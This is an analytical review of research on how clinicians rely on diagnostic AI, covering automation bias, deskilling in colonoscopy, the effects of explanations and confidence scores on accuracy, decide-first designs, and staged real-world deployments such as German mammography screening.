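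More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less. They were less likely to accept its correct advice (measured by RAIR) and more likely to resist its wrong advice (measured by RSR). The effect through trust was small, with 20 extra years of experience corresponding to a RAIR about two percentage points lower and an RSR about two points higher. The AI improved accuracy by 1.1 points for dermatologists with more than five years' experience and 0.7 points for those with less, but this difference was not statistically significant.

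Personality had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology, agreeing with statements such as "Technology is reliable", trusted this AI more. Through this greater trust, each extra point on the five-point scale corresponded to a RAIR about 2.5 points higher and an RSR about three points lower. Interest in technology, a sense of control over it and enjoyment of hard thinking had no clear effect.

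Confidence in a particular judgement may be more useful than experience or a trusting nature. Confident dermatologists were more often right and better at resisting wrong advice, and they were not significantly worse at accepting correct advice. Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from how close ratings were to the ends of the scale, rather than asking people how confident they were. The result still fits the earlier finding that expert dermatologists gained from AI when they were unsure and lost little by ignoring it when they were sure.

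### Physicians trained to use AI

Experience with AI is different from clinical experience, and a doctor who understands how language models fail might be better prepared for the models' mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

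Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Assessors scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The scores covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

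Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This difference is averaged over all cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other cases.

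Participants didn't have to use the AI's recommendations, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent in each group did. Making AI optional therefore didn't prevent the harm, even among people who had recently studied its weaknesses.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the training helped and that physicians without it would have done even worse. Flawed advice clearly led to worse results than sound advice, but the trial also had no group without AI, and some physicians might have misdiagnosed the same patients on their own.

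In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI used ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about how accurate each recommendation was likely to be scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, so training had evidently left room for improvement.

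### How much clinicians rely and how well they choose

The dermatology results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Experience may make clinicians less willing to follow AI without making them much better at deciding when to follow it. Experienced clinicians would then follow less wrong advice but also reject more advice that would have corrected their own errors, so the overall benefit of using AI could stay the same.

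Whether this extra caution improves decisions depends on how often the AI is right when the clinician is wrong. The dermatologists had 1,384 chances to correct a mistake by accepting advice, but only 569 chances to be misled. If their RAIR fell by two percentage points and their RSR rose by two, they would lose about 28 correct answers and gain about 11. The caution would do slightly more harm than good, though a net loss of 17 correct answers in more than 5,000 would be hard to detect. With a much less accurate AI, or with recommendations like those in the Pakistani trial, half of which contained errors, the same caution could well improve decisions.

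The experiments also use "experience" to mean different things. It protected most against wrong advice when the groups being compared differed most in their ability to do the task, as with radiologists and emergency physicians, or specialists and people who had been reading mammograms for five months. Experience made less difference among people who were already qualified. The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues had a median of six years' experience, and the dermatologists had an average of 15. The dermatologists' years of experience did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. Learning to do a task probably protects people from bad advice about it, but further years of practice seem to add less protection.

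Even the specialists' advantage may come partly from knowing more about X-rays, and not only from judging advice better. A radiologist who ignored all advice would make fewer mistakes on the wrongly advised cases than an emergency physician who did the same. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations unless they record each clinician's diagnosis before showing the advice. The radiologists in *Do as AI say* marked down wrong advice more than twice as heavily as the other physicians did, which is some evidence that specialists also judge advice better. But many of these radiologists still made the wrong diagnosis.

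The reason for the advantage may not matter to patients, and a hospital would still be right to prefer a specialist to a novice for checking a tool's output. It should be more careful about assuming that its most senior specialists are the safest users. Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to a tool on a realistic set of cases before deciding who should have it. Such a test would be more informative than a CV, but it would need many cases. A radiologist who resists half of all wrong advice in the long run could easily score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent on a test with 20 wrong recommendations.

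### Whether using AI erodes unaided skill

If independent skill protects clinicians from wrong advice, regular use of AI could weaken that protection by giving them less practice. Researchers call this loss of skill deskilling, and most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the live video, and a doctor who comes to rely on the markers may overlook a polyp that the AI misses.

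Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it. They measured the share of unaided colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, this share fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards, across 1,443 procedures by 19 endoscopists.

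This result is worrying, especially because the endoscopists were all experienced. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also have contributed to the fall. The endoscopists may also have found fewer adenomas because they searched less carefully, not because they had lost the ability to find them.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, which measured how often endoscopists found a polyp at least five millimetres across. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The seven classed as inexperienced had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more than 1,000.

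| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced endoscopists while they were using AI was statistically significant, and they did not clearly retain it afterwards. The remaining difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which endoscopist had done each procedure, because those who did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase had found more polyps from the start. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

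The trial was probably large enough to detect a loss like the one Budzyń and colleagues reported, which corresponds to a fall of about 27 per cent in the odds of finding an adenoma. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the change in the odds of finding a polyp plausibly lay between a 24 per cent fall and a 12 per cent rise. The comparison is approximate because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps. The evidence on novices is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

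The benefit to novices in this trial fits the common belief. A Danish trial of the same AI system suggests that experts can benefit too, but it doesn't show that novices fail to benefit. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), experts found adenomas in 59.9 per cent of patients with AI and 47.3 per cent without it, while the increase among non-experts was not statistically significant. But detection rose by almost the same amount across all 795 patients as among the experts' patients, so the non-experts probably gained about as much and saw too few patients for the increase to reach significance.

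Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Budzyń and colleagues because of timing. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas those in the Budzyń study were still using it for some patients while the researchers measured their performance on others. Doctors who are used to having help might search less thoroughly when they examine a patient without it, then recover once they know it has gone. This is plausible because an earlier study, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on.

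There is also some evidence against deskilling during continued use. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. But the study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

A hospital could test the timing explanation by switching AI off for randomly chosen patients, then removing it for everyone for several months. If detection without AI fell at first and recovered after the full removal, the endoscopists would have kept their skill but stopped using it fully. That would still be dangerous in a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would never go without AI long enough to recover.

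## Do explanations and confidence scores correct reliance?

Clinicians accept some wrong advice and reject some good advice because they often can't tell which is which. Many designers hope to solve this by adding explanations or confidence scores to the tool's answers. A radiologist who can see why the software flagged pneumonia, or with what confidence, might notice when it is wrong. Interviews with medical and AI experts in *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2024) suggest that physicians adjust their trust according to how understandable and reliable a system seems.

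The simplest thing a tool can show is its overall accuracy, such as "right 80 per cent of the time". It can also give a confidence score for each case, highlight the part of an image that most influenced its answer (often with a coloured heat map), or show similar past cases. Language models can write out an argument for their diagnosis. The overall accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so it doesn't help clinicians decide which advice to reject, though the other kinds of information could in principle.

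### Highlighted images

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had biased on purpose, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, and the biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray.

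The clinicians were 73 per cent accurate without AI. Predictions from the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, and this 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The heat maps contained a visible warning, but most clinicians who needed it seem to have missed it or not known what it meant.

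Researchers compared two kinds of explanation in another experiment, published in 2024. They gave 220 US physicians eight chest X-rays each, with advice that was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8 per cent accurate with boxes and 85.3 per cent accurate with examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, which is no clear difference.

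The physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, so they may not have realised that the boxes were influencing them. The experiment had no group without explanations. Radiologists prepared the boxes, so real software might produce less sensible ones.

Heat maps may also add little once clinicians have the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when a heat map was added. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated this one of its better studies, and only eight of the studies it covered (16 per cent) had a low risk of bias.

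### The breast cancer experiments

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) added explanations one at a time. Twenty-eight clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Each read ten images without AI, then ten at each of four stages with an AI that was 81 per cent accurate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) gives results on stress and mental demand from what appears to be the same experiment.

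| Information shown | Trust (five-point scale) | Accuracy (percentage points) | Stress (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis only | Reference | Reference | Reference |
| Plus probability of each diagnosis | −0.05 | +0.5 | +0.21 |
| Plus location of the tumour | +0.06 | −7.3 | +0.39 |
| Plus confidence in the location | −0.15 | −6.8 | +0.21 |

The two falls in accuracy and the largest rise in stress were statistically significant, but the changes in trust and mental demand were not. At the last stage, clinicians took longer over each image and found the AI harder to understand. They were still more accurate with AI than without it at every stage.

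These results give a hospital little reason to add tumour locations to this tool, but they don't prove that the locations caused the mistakes. All 28 clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could also have lowered their accuracy.

The 2025 paper also sorts the images by the AI's confidence. Seeing a confidence score below 90 per cent made clinicians trust the advice less, agree with it less and take longer to decide than when they saw no score. These effects are desirable if the AI was less accurate on those images. Scores of 90 per cent or more had no significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase.

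The abstract also reports that high confidence led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy, but the figures behind this look wrong. They show a significant fall of 1.5 points with high confidence and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points with low confidence. Both can be correct only if the first estimate was roughly 30 times as precise as the second, yet the results for trust and agreement were about equally precise in the two groups. Two of the numbers may have been swapped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that high confidence scores mislead clinicians, though they may well do so.

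### Accuracy on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that clinicians need to know how well a tool has performed on cases like the one in front of them. They base this on an experiment with 272 participants and five conditions, in which stating the tool's overall accuracy did not improve decisions but giving its accuracy on similar cases did. They say the accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

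*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment. The participants were US adults recruited through an online platform, not clinicians. Each participant read 40 short descriptions of people in California and guessed whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40, and participants learned the correct answer after every guess.

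To work out the AI's accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a second, simpler model, a decision tree, to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups step by step, using attributes such as age and job. The display showed how often the AI had been right about people in the same group as the current case.

The table compares each kind of information with seeing only the AI's prediction. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of following the advice were twice as high.

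| Added to the AI's prediction | Correct decisions | Odds ratio, AI right | Odds ratio, AI wrong and unsure | Odds ratio, AI wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People with no AI got 78.0 per cent right. Only the groups shown confidence scores or accuracy on similar people did significantly better.

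A general statement of the AI's overall accuracy seemed to make people follow its advice a little more often whether it was right or wrong (see the row for overall accuracy), although the increases for wrong advice were not statistically significant. Clinicians can also largely disregard such a statement, as Küper's dermatologists did.

Seeing the AI's accuracy on similar people helped participants choose which advice to follow. They followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice that came with a low accuracy figure. But when the AI made confident mistakes, participants were more likely to follow it than when they saw only its prediction, so the claim that Gurney and colleagues make about these mistakes doesn't hold for that comparison. Participants followed confident mistakes slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores did, but Behzad and colleagues found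 no significant difference between the two groups.

The way the researchers chose the cases made this result almost inevitable. Whenever the AI's confidence was high, they chose cases where its accuracy on similar people was also above 80 per cent. Both figures were therefore high for half of the AI's mistakes, and neither gave participants a reason to doubt it. A fairer test would include cases in which the AI is confident but has often been wrong about similar patients, since showing its accuracy on those patients would be most useful there. The test would also need to be run with clinicians.

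The closest evidence from physicians is the trial described in the previous section, in which doctors with AI training scored higher when they saw cues about how likely each recommendation was to be accurate.

### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation helps someone spot wrong advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. Suppose a tool reads 80 per cent of chest X-rays correctly. Its heat map covers a plausible part of the lung in 90 per cent of the cases it gets right and 80 per cent of those it gets wrong. A plausible map then raises the chance that the advice is right only from 80 to 82 per cent, which is too little to justify a radiologist feeling much surer. An implausible map lowers the chance to 67 per cent, which justifies a second look, although the tool is still more likely to be right than wrong.

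Some explanation methods support the AI's answer whether or not it is correct. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these. One showed images similar to the patient's, but only those with the diagnosis the AI had already chosen. The other used a language model to explain the AI's diagnosis. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the language model cited the mole's asymmetry in support of that diagnosis.

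In the first of two experiments, Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays and measured how AI advice changed their accuracy.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
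|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The four displays rank in the same order by how much they helped when the AI was right and by how much harm they did when it was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them judge its advice. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and the language model's advantage with correct advice was greatest when its explanations were poor.

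Overall, the language model's explanations still gave the largest improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for confidence scores alone, because the AI was usually right. Compared with confidence scores alone, the explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. With the same effects but a less accurate AI, they would do worse than confidence scores alone once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. If a study reports only average accuracy, readers can therefore mistake a persuasive explanation for an informative one.

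In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians suggested diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. The physicians gained most from the plain display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that these physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the lead author as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

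This comparison doesn't establish that, though it may be true. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers that bad advice could change. The public started at 69.7 per cent on a much easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Reasoning written by language models

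A step-by-step argument might be easier to check than a heat map, since a doctor can look for a faulty step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 US radiologists, who diagnosed 20 difficult cases from text and scans. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

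Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

Their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis, so part of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice. When the researchers kept only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this excluded some of the cases where AI support made the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

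The radiologists also gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often with reasoning (30 per cent of the time) as with a single diagnosis (25 to 31 per cent). If the reasoning had exposed the errors, the first figure should have been lower. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did worst, giving the model's wrong first choice 63 per cent of the time when its explanation was sound and 80 per cent when it was not. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives is supposed to stop doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early.

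Physicians may also have trouble judging how capable a model is from its reasoning. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of clinical cases by language models and by other physicians. They saw models with higher scores on standard medical tests as more capable, but the differences they perceived shrank as test scores rose. Two strong models could therefore look almost equally good to a doctor even if one makes clearly fewer mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, trust based on such impressions would have poor resolution. Alternatively, the physicians' impressions may have been accurate, because the tests consist mostly of set questions and leave out much of clinical reasoning, so further gains on them may matter little in practice. The study can't settle this because it compared physicians' impressions with test scores and did not track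 patient outcomes.

### When explanations and confidence scores help

Many studies do report benefits. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 examined explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnosis. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. At least seven studies found both, since the two counts total 60.

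This count of studies does not measure how well explanations work, and many of the studies could not have detected a failure to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Of the 57 studies in the review that measured trust, 41 asked people about it and only six checked whether it matched the AI's correctness. Some experiments leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so any feature that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have looked beneficial.

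Explanations are more likely to help when clinicians can check them against something they can see. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) looks for the features that dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names and outlines each feature it finds, so a dermatologist can look at that spot and disagree. In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with these explanations than with the predictions alone, and the improvement was unrelated to their experience. However, average accuracy can't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice or just accepted more good advice.

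The clinician also has to know enough to make the comparison, which is Jacovi's condition for intrinsic trust. Checking has to take less effort than redoing the whole task, or a busy clinician will skip it.

Confidence scores require less interpretation than explanations, but they have to match how often the tool is right. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) points out that many machine learning models, especially deep learning ones, give poorly calibrated scores. If a tool reports 95 per cent confidence in cases where it is right 70 per cent of the time, a doctor who believes the score will follow the tool too often. Doctors have to weigh even a well-calibrated score against their own ability. A doctor who would be right half the time should usually follow a tool that reports 65 per cent confidence, although that score may look like a reason to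 ignore it.

### Making clinicians decide first

A hospital can change how clinicians use the AI's advice instead of adding information to it. One way is cognitive forcing, which makes clinicians think about a case before they can accept an answer, for example by requiring them to record their own diagnosis first. This is meant to stop them from adopting the AI's view before they have formed their own.

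In both of their experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer before seeing the AI's advice or to see it from the start. Everyone answered twice, so both groups had the same chance to reconsider. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its advice from the start.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may also stick to it when the AI is right, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected their own participants did. Suppose a clinician and a tool disagree in 100 cases and the tool is right in 70. If answering first makes the clinician reject an extra tenth of both the good and the bad advice, it prevents three mistakes and causes seven. If the tool were right in only 30 cases, answering first would prevent seven mistakes and cause three.

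The requirement also takes time. An extra 15 seconds per scan would add 25 minutes to a day of 100 scans, and busy doctors might type anything just to reach the next screen. The requirement makes little sense for a sepsis alert about a patient nobody has examined yet. More elaborate designs don't necessarily work better. The staged display that Turchi and colleagues tried with dental specialists showed no sign of reducing reliance.

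Training is another option. Strong and colleagues found that studies with targeted training reported better diagnosis and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. But the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial still did much worse when some of the advice was flawed, so training alone is unlikely to be enough.

A hospital could limit the extra work by requiring clinicians to give a first answer only when the tool is unsure, which is when their judgement is most likely to help. But clinicians would then skip this check on the tool's confident mistakes, which a confidence score also makes them more likely to accept. Requiring a first answer in a random sample of the confident cases as well would catch a few of these mistakes and let the hospital estimate how often they occur.

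## Do laboratory findings hold in working clinics?

Most of the experiments described so far used old or invented cases on a screen, so mistakes could not harm anyone. Some of their findings seem to hold in working clinics. In recent deployments, clinicians using AI found more breast cancers in screening and made fewer errors in primary care, though they also ignored many alerts. Researchers have hardly tested others on real patients, including the finding that a persuasive explanation can make wrong advice more harmful.

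Field studies have their own weakness, because a hospital that introduces a tool usually trains its staff and changes its workflow at the same time. It may also let clinicians choose when to use the tool. If care then improves, it is hard to tell how much the software contributed.

### How the two kinds of study differ

AI tools have rarely been evaluated in situ, that is, in real clinical work with real patients, workflow and consequences. *Towards Clinically Useful AI* (Zając, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 98 per cent of research on AI in radiology between 2015 and 2019 consisted of retrospective studies, which use existing data.

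| | Laboratory experiment | In-situ evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and prevalence | Researchers choose the cases, often including far more disease and more AI mistakes than usual | Whoever comes in; the disease may be rare |
| Time | A run of similar cases, usually without interruption | Each case competes with other patients and phone calls |
| Consequences | None for patients | A mistake can harm a patient, and the clinician answers for it |
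| Access to the patient | Images or a written summary | Examination, questions, earlier records and further tests |
| Colleagues | Usually absent | Second readers, specialists, nurses and managers |
| Typical measurements | Accuracy, switching to right or wrong advice, stated trust | Overrides, errors in notes, detection rates, time taken, patient outcomes |
| What the results can show | Whether one feature changes decisions in that task | Whether care changed with the tool, but seldom which part of the change was responsible |

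How common a disease is could alone change how people respond to advice. In the German screening study described below, about six women in every 1,000 had breast cancer. A radiologist who expects cancer to be that rare has good reason to doubt any single alarm, whereas a participant in an experiment may expect to see a cancer every few minutes.

### Earlier cases in which results changed

The gap between experiments and practice is older than modern AI. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software for finding cancer on mammograms. The software helped in experiments, but in real screening it led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without improving cancer detection.

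In 2020, Beede and colleagues reported on 11 clinics in Thailand that used an American AI system to look for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The system rejected poor-quality photographs, which were hard to avoid in ordinary clinic rooms, and slow internet connections caused delays. Patients whose photographs the system couldn't grade might have to travel to a hospital for a referral they didn't need. More trust from the nurses would not have solved the two problems that Zając and colleagues identify: poor performance on local data and a planned workflow that didn't match how the clinics operated.

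Timing can also make a sound tool useless. Zając and colleagues describe a system at a US hospital that advised on whether to admit patients with heart problems. It needed blood marker results that arrived after the clinician had decided.

In a radiotherapy study by McIntosh and colleagues (2021), clinicians chose between treatment plans made by AI and by people, first in a simulation and then for patients who were about to receive the treatment. They chose the AI's plans less often when the patients were real. Rezaeian and colleagues cite this as a gap between trust in simulation and trust in clinical use, a reasonable interpretation because a poor choice in the simulation couldn't harm a patient. But the simulation came first, so the clinicians' experience with the tool and the mix of patients could also have affected their choices.

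TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, is a more encouraging case. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed patients at several hospitals and found that they were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than if nobody did. The university's figure of nearly 20 per cent fewer deaths, mentioned earlier, probably comes from this comparison. But TREWS was monitoring both groups, so the comparison shows the benefit of a prompt response more directly than the benefit of the software. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward, where patients would do better anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but it is hard to adjust for everything that makes a clinician respond quickly.

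Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed clinicians who used the system. The clinicians felt they worked in partnership with it, and had come to trust it through experience and experts' endorsement, without a deep understanding of machine learning. *MDEF-AI* mistakenly credits this study to Beede and says the study found that good "human-machine teaming" predicted adoption better than technical performance did. Interviews about a single system can't establish that, because the clinicians had no better or worse version to compare it with.

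### Evaluating a tool in stages

A hospital can discover many of these problems early by introducing a tool in stages.

1. Run the tool silently on current patients and compare its output with what happened.
2. Start a small live study in which a few clinicians use the tool and someone reviews every serious error.
3. Watch those clinicians work, and interview them about what helped and what got in the way.
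4. Log each alert and the response to it, including the clinician's earlier plan and any reason for overriding the advice.
5. Compare patient outcomes, ideally by randomly assigning clinicians or wards to use the tool.
6. Keep monitoring, because patients, staff habits and the software will change.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI found more cancers than the first human reader in a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. These cases differed enough from the past ones that the AI needed new thresholds.

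Watching clinicians work can reveal problems that logs and tests miss. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Staff who sat with clinicians noticed that the tool's responses were arriving late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Tests before the launch had not shown this. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

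DECIDE-AI, published by Vasey and colleagues in 2022, is a reporting guideline for small studies of AI tools in live clinical use. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The copy printed in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. One item calls for a description of the intended users and how the tool will fit into the patient's care. For later trials, SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol and CONSORT-AI to the report of the results, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

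The DECIDE-AI checklist came out of a consensus process with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups. Other researchers have since used it to score published studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, for example, scored the six eligible studies it found among 5,987 search results. This shows that reviewers can apply the checklist, but not that following it leads to safer tools, since a study could report every item and still describe a harmful system.

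*MDEF-AI* is broader and less tested. It proposes a chain of effects from the tool's features to how clinicians interact with it, how they respond, the quality of their decisions and finally patient safety. In this framework, the clinical setting affects every link, and three feedback loops operate over time: clinicians adjust their trust, the organisation improves the system, and people may lose skills they no longer practise. There is evidence for some of the links, such as automation bias, but the paper describes the framework as a whole as untested.

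The most original idea in *MDEF-AI* is "AI omission trust", the tendency to take the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. For example, a nurse might recheck a patient's vital signs less often because the sepsis tool has not raised an alert. If the patient then deteriorates, the incident report will probably record a human oversight and not mention the software. *MDEF-AI* suggests measuring how often staff recheck patients after a low-risk result, compared with staff who have no AI. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly.

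### Breast screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, the largest of the recent deployments, and analyses the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either saw something suspicious, a group of radiologists met to decide whether to recall her for more tests.

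The AI came from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. It tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists first read the most suspicious 1.5 per cent without help, and if they saw nothing wrong, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

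The adjustment was essential because radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the "normal" examinations quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so women with cancer were more likely to end up in the group without AI. Their reasons for switching were partly practical, since at first the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images together, and its annotations were difficult to display alongside those from other software at group meetings. The choice of viewer was therefore not a reliable measure of trust in the AI.

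Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, based on who read it and whether it had a "normal" tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. As a check, they applied the same method to a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found almost none.

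Some imbalance between the groups may remain. Among examinations without a "normal" tag, the AI classified 3.7 per cent as highly suspicious in the group that used it and 3.3 per cent in the other group. The adjustment for who read the images may account for this difference, but if it doesn't, the AI group had slightly more cancers to find.

The safety net works much like a judge-then-advise experiment, because radiologists commit to a judgement before they see the advice. They saw alerts for 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 (48 per cent). Of the women whose assessments changed, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

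Most of the accepted alerts were therefore false alarms. But accepting an alert only led the group to discuss the case, and half of these women were never recalled. This supports the critics' point that experiments can exaggerate the harm of following wrong advice when they leave out later steps in care.

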